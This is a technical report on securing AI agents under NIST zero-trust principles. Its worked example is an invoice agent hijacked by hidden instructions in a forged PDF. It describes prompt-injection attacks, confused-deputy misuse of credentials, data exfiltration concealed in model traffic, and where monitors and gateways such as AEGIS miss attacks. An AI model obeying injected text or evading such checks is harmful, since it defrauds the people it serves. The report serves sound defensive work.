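Suppose the threshold is 0.75. The manager logs in correctly at midnight from an unfamiliar country, on a laptop that needs updating, and requests something slightly unusual. She gets 1 for identity, 0.5 for her device, 0 for time and location, and 0.5 for behaviour, so her total is 0.6 and the engine refuses the request. The agent then requests a payment to an account it added a minute ago. Its identity is valid, its server is fully patched, and it is running at its usual time and location, so its first three values are all 1. Even if the engine rates its behaviour as highly suspicious, at 0.2, the total is 0.84 and the payment goes through.

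Even a behaviour value of 0 would leave the agent with a score of 0.8, because the other three terms are always at their maximum for a program on a well-run server. Those terms raise the score whether or not the agent has been hijacked. The manufacturer could change the weights, but for payments a fixed condition is easier to get right. With a fixed condition, a missing telephone check blocks the payment regardless of the other evidence.

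The engine can also evaluate each request alone or in light of the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues call these approaches singular and contextual, and warn that a singular algorithm can miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. The invoice fraud is such an attack, because the agent is allowed both to change bank details and to pay suppliers. A contextual algorithm could detect that one closely followed the other. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, and consider those that also use scoring the most adaptable. A checklist can take history into account too, as the 90-day rule does.

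### Resources and communication

Darapaneni and colleagues' book has a table of what each tenet requires when the subject is an AI agent. Their readings are mostly sensible, but they rest partly on the mistaken claims that NIST's "subject" always means a user or a device and that "access" always means reading or writing. NIST's definition of a subject covers non-human entities, and Rose and colleagues give deletion as an example of a privilege and mention policies on actions as well as policies on access.

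The first tenet still applies, but it covers more resources. Darapaneni and colleagues add the agent's tools, its memories and the endpoint through which it reaches the model. For the manufacturer, the resources are the mailbox, the accounting system, the bank's payment service, the model and anything the agent stores between tasks.

However, the architecture mainly protects resources from subjects, and in the invoice fraud the harm starts with a resource. The mail server correctly delivers an email, and the email redirects the agent. Rose and colleagues say that no resource is inherently trusted, but they describe checking the state of a device or its software, and a well-maintained mail server would pass that check and still deliver the fraudster's PDF.

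The mailbox also falls partly outside the tenets' scope. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous, public-facing processes because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on strangers. Anyone can write to the invoice address, and the agent connects that mailbox to the accounting system, so strangers' emails can influence requests that the tenets cover.

The second tenet, on secure communication, applies to an agent unchanged but achieves less. With encryption and authentication, the agent can verify that it is talking to the real mail server, but not who wrote the PDF. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore add "message provenance", a record of where a message came from.

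Encryption can also hide what a hijacked agent sends out. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study agents on the powerful computing clusters that scientists share. A hijacked agent there can put confidential data into its ordinary requests to the model's provider, which the cluster has to allow and its monitoring tools can't read. Rose and colleagues expected that monitoring tools would be unable to read much of the traffic, and suggested analysing details such as its source and destination. Here the destination would be the usual one, but an unusually large volume of data might still reveal the leak.

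### Sessions with hundreds of tool calls

Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but their third tenet refers to access for each session, which leaves some room for interpretation. They allow that the system may have evaluated trust only "sometime recently" and not immediately before a transaction.

That is a reasonable compromise for a person, whose aims usually don't change within a few minutes, but an agent's aims can change in the middle of a session. Suppose the invoice agent works through 60 invoices overnight, making five tool calls for each, and the 31st is a forgery containing a fraudster's instructions. The policy engine approved the session before the first call. The agent starts work on the forged invoice by the 151st call, still under an approval given before it had read those instructions.

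Darapaneni and colleagues recommend authorising each action separately and tying a session to one task, with no standing access. The manufacturer could treat each invoice as a task. If the agent also started every invoice with an empty context and no shared memory, the hidden note in the 31st invoice couldn't affect the 29 still in the queue. It could still affect the 31st, so the bank-details change and the payment would each need separate authorisation.

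Making more access decisions also increases dependence on the components that make them. Rose and colleagues warn that work suffers when a gateway is slow or can't reach the policy engine, and tell organisations to provide enough capacity. An agent that makes 300 calls a night might strain that capacity, while a manager who logs in twice a day barely uses it.

### Evidence about a subject with no working hours

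The fourth tenet bases access on evidence such as the software on a device, its location, the time of the request and the subject's usual behaviour. Rose and colleagues give the example of an accountant who normally uses the financial system in business hours but tries to access it at night from an unrecognised location. For the invoice agent, a request at 3 a.m. is normal and the location never changes.

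Past behaviour is more useful, but an agent's is less stable than a person's. Rose and colleagues also give the example of a human resources employee who usually opens 20 to 30 records a day and triggers an alert by requesting more than 100. The invoice agent's workload might triple at the end of a quarter, or its vendor might release a new model that looks up twice as many records per invoice. Rose and colleagues suggest running new policies in a reporting-only mode at first, to learn what normal activity looks like. The manufacturer would probably have to repeat this after each significant change of model, and the policies would protect it less during that time.

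Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical purchasing agent that places forty bad orders because of text on a vendor's catalogue page. The agent's identity is valid, its software environment complies with policy, its role permits the orders, and it places them during business hours, so a policy engine that checks only these facts approves all forty.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose four other inputs to the access decision: the authority delegated to the agent, the source of the instruction behind the action, the action's value, and whether anyone can reverse it. NIST's fourth tenet allows all of these because its list of attributes is open-ended. Value and reversibility are fairly easy to supply, because the gateway can read the amount of a payment and the company knows that it may not get the money back. The source of an instruction is much harder to establish, and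 they acknowledge that the policy depends on the agent's software labelling it accurately.

### The security posture of a model

Under the fifth tenet, the organisation monitors the security posture of its assets, meaning their current state of protection, and can refuse requests from a device that has known vulnerabilities or that an attacker has taken over. The tenet applies easily to the server that runs the invoice agent. Darapaneni and colleagues extend it to the agent's configuration, its model version and the integrity of its memory.

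All of those checks are worthwhile, but the hijacked invoice agent could pass every one. Reading the hidden note doesn't change the model or the configuration, and it changes the memory only if the agent saves something. The program and server stay the same, but the agent is no longer safe to trust with a payment once it has opened the PDF. A useful measure of posture would therefore have to include what the agent has read during the current task. At a minimum, the system could record that the task now contains text from an outsider and stop trusting the agent as it did before.

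Li and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent has valid credentials and legitimate permissions, so it passes both authentication and authorisation. Their system, AEGIS, therefore monitors each agent's requests to the operating system and compares them with a profile of what its task requires, including permitted files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data. It can slow, suspend or stop an agent that goes outside its profile.

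In their tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers had implemented and raised no false alarms on the legitimate workflows they tried. The median delay was under a second when the system checked once per second. The results are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and they tested only four kinds of attack. They report that the profiles alone achieved only 75% detection. AEGIS reached 100% by adding signatures, which recognise known patterns of injected text and which a new attack might avoid.

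The forged invoice would be a difficult case for this approach, because the agent stays within its permitted tools and addresses. The profile would need a more specific rule about which accounts the agent may pay, and someone who understands invoices would have to write that rule.

### Checking again and keeping records

The sixth tenet requires the system to keep re-evaluating trust while a subject works. Rose and colleagues list several events that could prompt a new check, including a request for a new resource, unusual activity and an attempt to modify a resource. The last is especially relevant to the invoice fraud, because the agent has to modify the supplier's record before it can pay the fraudster.

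It is less obvious what the system should do at that point. It might ask a person to log in again with a second factor, such as a code on her phone, which would stop a thief who has only her password. Asking the agent to authenticate again would catch an impostor but not a hijacked agent, whose software can still present a valid credential.

The system could instead ask the manager, who has a phone and, more importantly, knows something about the supplier. But if it asked her about all 60 invoices, she would soon stop reading the questions. Rose and colleagues warn that continual prompts cause usability problems, and they cite research on "security fatigue", in which constant security demands make people less productive. The manufacturer would do better to have the system ask her only about changes of bank details and unusual payments.

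Darapaneni and colleagues interpret the sixth tenet as requiring a check at every tool call, with the ability to revoke access mid-task. Revocation can leave work half done. If the system lets an agent change a supplier's bank details to a fraudster's and then stops it before the payment, the next genuine invoice could still be paid to the fraudster unless someone finds and undoes the change.

The seventh tenet, on collecting information, is the easiest to apply to agents, although an ordinary access log isn't enough. It would show that the agent changed a record at 02:14 and made a payment at 02:15. To find out why, an investigator needs to know which documents the agent had read and which model it was running. Darapaneni and colleagues would record these details, along with the permission used and the source of the instruction, each time the agent proposes an action.

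Such a detailed log is itself sensitive. The manufacturer's log would contain suppliers' bank details and possibly the full text of their emails. Rose and colleagues warn that stored monitoring data becomes a target for attackers and that logged traffic may contain private information, so the log needs its own strict access rules.

### What NIST said about non-person entities in 2020

Rose and colleagues' short section on non-person entities, 5.7, covers software that helps run the zero-trust architecture, including AI that manages network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. The section does not describe an agent that pays invoices, but several of its warnings apply to one.

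NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls the authentication of software agents "an open issue". It notes that software may face weaker authentication requirements than a person, such as an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests) instead of multi-factor authentication. The invoice agent's payment key is an example. The document also warns that an attacker could steal an agent's credentials and impersonate it.

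The most relevant warning from Rose and colleagues is that an attacker might "induce or coerce" the software into doing something that the attacker has no right to do. This is the confused deputy problem. The warning dates from August 2020, but it describes the forged invoice quite accurately. Rose and colleagues offer no remedy for it in that section. They do suggest regular retuning, but for a different problem, in which automated tools mistake harmless activity for attacks or attacks for harmless activity.

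Section 5.7 would apply directly to the manufacturer if it used a language model to make the policy engine's decisions. Such a model might recognise a suspicious invoice that no fixed rule covers. But if it read the invoice, the fraudster could write instructions for the policy engine as well as for the agent, and the separation between the control plane and the data plane would no longer protect the engine.

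### Workload identity in SP 800-207A

NIST returned to the identity of software in September 2023 with a companion publication, SP 800-207A, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023). It covers applications made up of many small services that call one another, often across several companies' data centres. A payment application, for example, might have one service that looks up suppliers, another that checks limits and a third that contacts the bank.

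In such an application, a network address is weak evidence of who is calling, because a service can run in several places. Chandramouli and Butcher therefore say that rules based on network addresses are not enough, and they add "identity-tier" policies, which depend on the authenticated identities of the users and services involved. Each running service needs a workload identity, a credential that belongs to the program and not to the person who installed it. They give SPIFFE, a framework for issuing these identities, as an example of the infrastructure required.

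Gateways and "sidecar" proxies enforce the policies. A sidecar is a small program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic, so developers don't have to build the checks into the service. In one of Chandramouli and Butcher's examples, a policy lets one service connect to another only to read information under a particular path. The manufacturer could write a similar policy that lets the invoice agent read purchase orders but not alter supplier records.

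This partly answers the question that section 5.7 left open in 2020, since it lets software authenticate without using a person's login. Chandramouli and Butcher also describe tokens that carry a user's identity through the application. The policy engine could then identify both the program that made a request and the person behind it. Delegation to an AI agent, however, raises further difficulties about whose authority the agent is using.

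Workload identity is more informative for an ordinary service than for an agent. A currency-conversion service runs the same code every time, so once the manufacturer has reviewed that code, a valid identity is good evidence of what the service will do. The invoice agent's identity can show which program is requesting a change to the bank details, but not whether that program is following the manager's instructions or the fraudster's.

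## How does an agent prove who it is and on whose behalf it acts?

A workload identity shows which program is calling the accounting system, but not who asked the program to act. The manufacturer needs both facts to decide whether to allow a request and later to work out who was responsible for it. It currently has neither, because the invoice agent signs in as the accounts payable manager.

### How borrowed and shared logins hide who acted

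Suppose an €18,000 payment to the fraudster, logged under the manager's name, is discovered a month later. She doesn't remember making it, but neither she nor the bank can prove whether she or the agent did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that sharing credentials with agents creates such accountability gaps. They matter most where a service needs non-repudiation, evidence strong enough that a party can't later deny a transaction. The post gives payments as an example.

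The same thing happens when people run an agent on their laptops under their own user accounts. NIST notes that such an agent can impersonate the user and act with very broad access, and that the company then struggles to keep a central record of its agents.

The manufacturer might try to solve the problem with a service account called "accounts-bot". If the invoice agent, a reporting script and the nightly backup all use it, the log will record only that accounts-bot changed a supplier's bank details at 02:14. An investigator can't tell from that entry which program made the change or on whose behalf. Each program's own records might show this, but a hijacked or faulty program may have written misleading ones. The company also can't lock out the agent without stopping the backups.

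An API key that only the agent uses is better than a borrowed or shared credential, but NIST points out that a static key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can call the service. The log would record only that the caller had the key. Borrowed and shared credentials also tend to give the agent more access than its task needs, which is why OWASP covers them under ASI03.

### A separate identity for the agent

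In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. An agent that serves the whole company acts under its own name, with permissions limited to that work. An agent that helps a particular employee also attaches the employee's identity to every request. The request then succeeds only if both the employee and the agent have the necessary rights, and the logs record both identities together.

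The invoice agent does both kinds of work. Overnight it processes the company's invoice queue under its own name. In the afternoon a clerk might ask it to handle one invoice, and the requests it makes for her should carry her name too. If she may edit supplier records but the agent may not, the accounting system rejects the agent's edit. Likewise, if the agent can read every supplier's orders but the clerk deals only with domestic suppliers, she can't use the agent to look up a foreign supplier's orders.

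The agent's program still has to prove that it is the invoice agent. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE as one way to do this. With SPIFFE, trusted software on each machine inspects any program that requests an identity. It might check which system account is running the program and which software package it came from. If the details match an entry the company registered in advance, the program receives a certificate with its name on it. The certificate typically expires within hours, and the trusted software renews it automatically, so nobody has to store a password for the agent.

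The identity check applies to the program around the model and doesn't depend on anything the model writes. Instructions hidden in a PDF therefore can't change the agent's identity, but they can still lead the agent to misuse it.

### Credentials that expire, and credentials the agent never sees

Suppose the agent copies its payment key into a log file on Friday and a thief finds the file on Monday. If the key is permanent, the thief can still use it. A credential that lasts ten minutes would no longer work, although a thief who read the log as it was being written could make a payment before the credential expired.

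Thakker therefore recommends tying a credential to the machine that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which NIST mentions, has a similar effect. The program signs each request with a secret key that it never shares, and the service rejects a credential that arrives without a matching signature. Thakker also warns about refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new short-lived credentials. If a long-lived refresh token is stored next to a ten-minute credential, a thief can take the refresh token instead.

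The manufacturer's bank accepts only a static key. Thakker says the only way to keep the key out of the agent for services like this is to use a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the key to each request. But a proxy that adds the key to any request is also a confused deputy. The fraudster can use the key without stealing it by getting the agent to send the wrong request.

Thakker proposes giving the proxy a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of permitted destinations. The list wouldn't stop the invoice fraud, because the fraudulent request goes to the usual bank. The proxy would also have to check the amount and the receiving account.

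### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program access a service on someone's behalf without holding that person's password. The person signs in to an authorisation server, which issues the program a token. The token is usually a signed block of data that lists what the program may do, and the service checks the signature and the list before it acts. Booth and colleagues note that MCP already uses OAuth as its main way to authorise agents.

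A basic OAuth token may not distinguish the clerk from an agent working for her. An extension called OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, can show the difference. A program sends the authorisation server one token for the person whose authority it wants to use and another that proves its own identity. The server returns a new token. Under the standard, the arrangement is impersonation if the new token names only the person, and delegation if it names both the person and the program.

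In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in, published South's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. South proposes that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. An agent would prove the scope of that authority and remain distinguishable from the user. South also wants vendors to avoid inventing their own identity systems for agents, because developers would have to build a new connection for each system and each would have its own weaknesses. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, which sets out core principles called "agentic identity imperatives".

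### A worked example with three tokens

A clerk at the manufacturer has broad rights in the accounting system. She wants the invoice agent to handle one invoice for €6,200. The invoice agent uses a sub-agent, the matching agent, to compare invoices with purchase orders.

1. The clerk signs in to the accounts portal, an ordinary program, which receives token A with her full rights. She selects the invoice and passes it to the agent.
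2. The portal keeps token A. It obtains a hand-over token that covers only this invoice and sends it to the invoice agent.
3. The invoice agent's program takes the hand-over token and its own SPIFFE identity to the authorisation server and receives token B.
4. The invoice agent's program obtains a narrower hand-over token for the matching agent, which exchanges it in the same way for token C.

| Field | Token A (clerk) | Token B (invoice agent) | Token C (matching agent) |
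|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: whose authority it is | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Actor: who is using it | None | Invoice agent | Matching agent, with the invoice agent listed as the previous actor |
| Scope: what it permits | For all suppliers: read purchase orders, change supplier records, order payments up to €20,000 | For one supplier: read purchase orders, order one payment of €6,200 to the account on record | For one supplier: read purchase orders |
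| Audience: where it works | Accounting system and payment gateway | Accounting system and payment gateway | Accounting system |
| Expiry | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

The hand-over tokens work only at the authorisation server, so the accounting system would reject them. Without them, the invoice agent would have to pass on token B, and the matching agent could then order the payment itself. Thakker also objects that forwarding tokens makes every program along the way a place to steal them.

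If the invoice is the forged one, the matching agent reads the hidden note about a change of bank and calls the accounting system to change the supplier's bank details. Token C permits only reading, so the gateway blocks the call and logs the attempt with the names of the clerk and both agents.

The matching agent might then ask the authorisation server for a token that lets it change supplier records. The clerk has that right, so a server that checked only her rights would issue the token. A well-configured server uses a stricter rule, in which ∩ means "only what appears in both":

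new rights = rights requested ∩ rights in the hand-over token ∩ rights the company allows that agent

The request is for permission to change records, but the hand-over token permits only reading orders. These permissions don't overlap, so the matching agent gets no token.

It can still tell the invoice agent that the supplier has moved to a new bank. Even if the invoice agent accepts this, token B doesn't let it change the record either. It can at most pay €6,200 to the supplier's existing account, which would be an annoying mistake but wouldn't enrich the fraudster. The payment gateway also has to record that it has already accepted token B for one payment, because the token doesn't change after use.

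This protection depends on details that the manufacturer could easily get wrong. Token exchange allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. Traditional OAuth scopes are also coarse, and one may be just the word "payments". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension for more detailed permissions, such as the amount and recipient in token B. Software outside the model should choose the scope at each hand-over, since a hijacked model could pass on all its permissions. Token B would also permit the payment to the fraudster's account if someone had put that account into the supplier's record the week before.

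### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST opened its project on these questions in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, with comments due by 2 April. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, runs the project. The paper covers agents that gather information and may act on it. It excludes language models that work only from their training data or only look up documents before answering.

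The paper proposes work on identifying agents, authorising them, delegating access to them, logging their actions and tracking the data that reaches them. Tracking data would help with the forged invoice, because the company could base its decision partly on whether an instruction came from the manager or a stranger's PDF. Its discussion of delegation is mostly questions, such as how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

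Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though they say later phases could cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use. The first phase therefore covers the invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that contacts it. This is a practical place to start because the manufacturer can register its own agent but can't make a supplier do the same.

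NIST received around 650 emails in response to the paper, most with dozens of pages attached, according to NIST's Ryan Galluzzo in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He says standards are normally more mature by the time the NCCoE starts this kind of work. Respondents disagreed over whether agents need entirely new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more favoured extensions. NIST also decided to look at consumer uses, which the concept paper had left for later.

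In *Back to the Future*, which followed on 27 August, NIST draws on those comments to argue that most of the problems with agent identity are decades old and that companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. It is less confident about agents that consumers use. A shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password.

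The post also warns against asking people to approve too much. Attackers already send floods of login prompts until a tired user accepts one, and NIST expects agents that send frequent requests to train users to click "allow" in the same way. Elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a request for more information reach the user in the middle of a task, is another danger. It is useful when the agent needs to know which of two invoices the clerk meant, but an agent could also use it to ask for her password. The MCP specification warns against using it to request sensitive information.

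On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, set out ten tenets for both companies and consumers. Biometric Update condenses the ten into a few broader requirements:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
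- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

Token C partly meets these. It names the matching agent, links the agent's work to the clerk and expires after two minutes, and the gateway enforces the token's limits whatever the model outputs. The manufacturer would still need to build the protected log and the means of revocation, and set a rule for when to involve a person.

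NIST admits that current standards don't yet meet every tenet. Biometric Update reports that the project is meant to close the gap with demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with example systems and build details. A company that needs an agent now will have to make many of these choices before the guide appears. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis.

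### Chains of several delegations

The example had one clerk, two agents and a single authorisation server. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, describes how quickly longer chains become harder. When one agent calls another, which then calls a service, the service often sees only the second agent's credential. It can't tell what the user originally agreed to unless the system is designed to pass that information along and check it. Permit.io sells products for this sort of problem, but its description fits the way ordinary tokens work.

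Token exchange can record the whole chain of actors, as token C does. However, the standard requires services to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Suppose the manufacturer wants to refuse any payment request that has passed through an agent with access to the open web. The payment gateway can't use the list of earlier actors to enforce that rule without violating the standard. The authorisation server could apply the rule when it issues each token, if the same server handles every step. NIST mentions the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry a request's context along such a chain and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

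South also treats agents that act for several users separately. If the clerk and the manager both give the invoice agent instructions in a shared chat, it isn't clear whose rights should apply. Limiting the agent to the rights they share is safe but may block work the manager is entitled to request. Combining their rights would let the clerk use the manager's.

Even a complete chain doesn't show that the person wanted the particular action. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raises this problem in Biometric Update's conference report. An agent may be able to show that its user logged in properly but not that she intended this payment. Token B gives some evidence of the clerk's intent, because the portal wrote the invoice she chose and its amount into the token, but she may have chosen a forged invoice.

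### Agents from other organisations

Suppose the steel supplier also has an agent, which asks the manufacturer's agent to record a new bank account. A certificate might prove that the request came from a program on the supplier's servers. The manufacturer would still need to know whether the supplier had authorised this agent to change its bank details, or only to ask when an invoice would be paid.

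Governments face the same question when agents submit forms for citizens and companies. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rates existing public systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action is within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

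Eichholtzer says that each grant of authority should record who gave it, who may use it, whom it represents, what it permits, how long it lasts and whether the holder can pass it on. A service could keep these records itself, look them up in an authoritative source, or accept a signed document that the agent carries. The manufacturer could use any of these with a regular supplier. A signed document works without a connection to the supplier, so the manufacturer might not notice that the supplier had withdrawn it.

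### Revoking access in the middle of a task

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time has the same difficulty, because it doesn't contact the authorisation server and so continues to accept the token after the server has revoked it. Suppose the invoice agent's overnight job uses ten-minute tokens and makes a call every six seconds. If a security alert arrives two minutes after the server issued a token, the agent can make another 80 calls before that token expires.

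The manufacturer could shorten the tokens' lifetime, or have the accounting system check each token with the authorisation server before acting. Both options increase traffic to that server, and the second also stops the agent's work whenever the server is down. A reasonable compromise is to check with the server before payments and changes of bank details, and to rely on token expiry for reading purchase orders.

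Revoking the invoice agent's token also doesn't automatically cancel a token that the matching agent obtained through it. The server would have to track which tokens came from which and notify every affected service. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several companies and standards groups wanted revocation at machine speed in their responses to a separate NIST request for information on securing agents. That aim is sensible, but revocation can't recover a payment the bank has already sent.

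Access can also last too long because nobody remembers to remove it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes work by the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, on the identities and unused credentials that remain after a company retires an agent. The group also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its authorisation stays the same. For example, if the manufacturer gives the invoice agent a tool for running code, someone needs to reconsider the permissions it received when it could only read and pay invoices.

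Booth and colleagues suggest that companies could revoke agents' identities using SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. The manufacturer would also need a rule for long tasks. If the clerk asks the agent to chase a missing credit note and leaves the company two weeks later, the agent may still be working under her name. Her departure should end the agent's authority, and another employee should have to renew it before the agent continues.

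## How is each tool call checked, and how well do the checks work?

The invoice agent can have its own name, a ten-minute token and a clerk's authority, and still order a payment that nobody at the company wanted. The manufacturer therefore needs to check the payment itself before the bank receives it, and has to decide where the check runs and what evidence it uses. Published tests suggest that both choices affect how many attacks get through and how much ordinary work the check blocks.

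### Where the check can run

NIST's architecture puts an enforcement point between the subject and the resource. For an AI agent, that point could go in at least three places, and the information available differs at each.

| Position | What a check there can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The user's request, the documents read so far and the proposed call | Requests that reach the tool by another route |
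| A gateway in front of the tools | The tool's name, its inputs and its result | What the agent does without the gateway, such as reading its own memory |
| The resource | Its own records, and requests from every program | Why the agent made the request |

A check in the agent's own software runs after the model produces a tool call and before the software carries it out. It can compare the call with the clerk's request and take into account that the agent has just opened a stranger's PDF. But it covers only calls that pass through that software. If the manufacturer later gave the agent a tool for running scripts, a script could contact the accounting system directly, bypassing the check.

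A gateway is a separate program, and the agent can't bypass it as long as the gateway holds the only working credentials. But it covers less of the agent's work than checks built into the agent. The agentgateway project (2026) describes its gateway as covering the moments before and after each call to a tool or to the model. Checks on the agent's start-up, inputs, final outputs and shutdown need extra code inside the agent.

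A check at the resource applies no matter who makes the request. The accounting system can detect that a bank account is one minute old, but not that a PDF prompted the change. The bank has even less information, because it has no access to the manufacturer's purchase orders.

An organisation can also confine the agent's tools in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares this with a guard that inspects each proposed call. The guard checks the file path the agent wrote, while the sandbox checks the file that the path actually leads to, which may not be the one it appears to name. When the agent sends a message to an outside service, the guard can read the contents, but the sandbox can check only the destination.

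### Fixed rules on the tool and its inputs

A fixed rule, such as the 90-day rule for bank accounts, checks the tool's name, its inputs and perhaps some records that the company trusts. It always gives the same result for the same information, and no wording in a PDF can override it. It is hard to write rules that stop the attack and still let people work.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and many of the rules were faulty. An instruction to authenticate the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. Another rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

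Yu and colleagues at the company Corners therefore added an automatic check that compares each rule with the tools' descriptions. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. A rule can pass that check and still be wrong for the job, so they also replayed rules against recordings of the agent's earlier runs. During development, the replays exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

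The manufacturer has one agent and a few tools, so it could write its rules by hand. It should still test them on last month's genuine payments before using them to block anything.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its source and copies that label to anything the system derives from the data. Text from the fraudster's PDF would get the label "outsider". If the model reads that text and then proposes a payment, the payment inherits the label, and the gateway can check it more strictly.

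*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the common aim of such systems as ensuring that the agent's planner never bases a decision on untrusted data. It contrasts them with detectors that look for suspicious text. Detectors rely on recognising signs of an attack, so they can't guarantee that they will catch every one. Labels are based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't change them by rewording it.

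Labels spread from emails to the payments they prompt. This is a problem for the manufacturer because its invoice agent's whole job is to act on emails from outsiders, so nearly every genuine payment would carry the same label as a forged one.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes one way to limit this: replacing data with variables that the system can track. For example, the planning model would work with "the invoice number from this PDF" as a placeholder and never read the PDF itself. Ordinary software could then use the number to look up the purchase order and take the receiving account from the supplier's record. The survey also covers systems that trace influence by running the agent's steps more than once or by asking a language model to do it. It finds that tracking by variables or repeated execution adds substantial delay.

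Checking tool calls can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Yu and colleagues summarise results for CaMeL, a system that separates planning from untrusted data and tracks what each value may be used for. CaMeL stopped every attack for some models. In its headline configuration, it completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

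### A second model as judge

A second language model can check whether a proposed call fits the task. It might flag a change to the supplier's bank details as unusual when the task is to record an invoice, even if no rule covers that case.

A judge that reads the PDF is exposed to the fraudster's instructions, as is a policy engine run by a language model, but a judge that doesn't read it may miss the only clue that something is wrong. A judge also slows the agent down. Yu and colleagues tested their own rebuild of PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the entire dialogue before every call that changes something, and found that it made the average run 74% longer. Their own fixed rules took microseconds per decision.

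### A payment policy and two requests

Suppose the manufacturer installs a payment gateway with this short policy:

1. The agent may order payments only to suppliers in the accounting system.
2. The receiving account must match the supplier's record. It must have been there for at least 90 days, unless the manager has recorded a telephone check.
3. The amount must be no more than €20,000 and no more than the unpaid balance of an open purchase order.
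4. The gateway refuses everything else, including any request it can't evaluate.

The gateway gets the account's age and the order's balance from the accounting system and ignores any values the agent supplies for them.

Request A comes from the forged invoice. The company hasn't yet removed the agent's right to edit supplier records, so the agent has changed the bank details and now requests a payment of €18,000 to the new account. Request B starts with a forged email in the steel supplier's name, which says that an order has shipped and €9,400 is due today. The steel is still in the supplier's yard.

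| Rule | Request A: €18,000 | Request B: €9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier | Pass | Pass |
| Receiving account | Fail: one minute old, with no telephone check | Pass: on record for four years |
| Amount | Pass | Pass: equal to the open order |
| Result | Blocked | Paid |

Request B breaks no rule. The money goes to the real supplier, so the fraudster gains nothing at first. But the fraudster may have an accomplice there, or may later pose as the manufacturer and ask the supplier to send a refund to another account. At the very least, the manufacturer has paid for steel it doesn't have.

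Yu and colleagues saw a similar result in a simulated bank. Their rule let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted the attacker's payment to someone already in that history, and the rule allowed it.

The other kinds of check may not handle Request B any better. Data tracking would show that an outsider's email prompted the payment, but that is true of every genuine invoice too. A judge would probably approve the payment, because the email is about an open order and the agent's task is to pay suppliers. A rule requiring the warehouse to record the delivery before payment would block Request B, but it would also block legitimate requests for deposits.

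### Watching behaviour on a shared cluster

AEGIS, the monitoring system for shared scientific computers, reacts only after an agent's program has started to act. Li and colleagues tested it against four attacks: planted text in shared files, planted text in a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. They ran each attack three times on real hardware, and AEGIS detected it every time.

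They also ran the attacks against four better-known defences in a controlled test environment. Monitoring of outgoing data, auditing of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four kinds of attack. Software that checked each agent separately for unusual behaviour caught none. The legitimate workflows that raised no false alarms contained only 42 actions, a small sample for predicting false alarms on a busy cluster.

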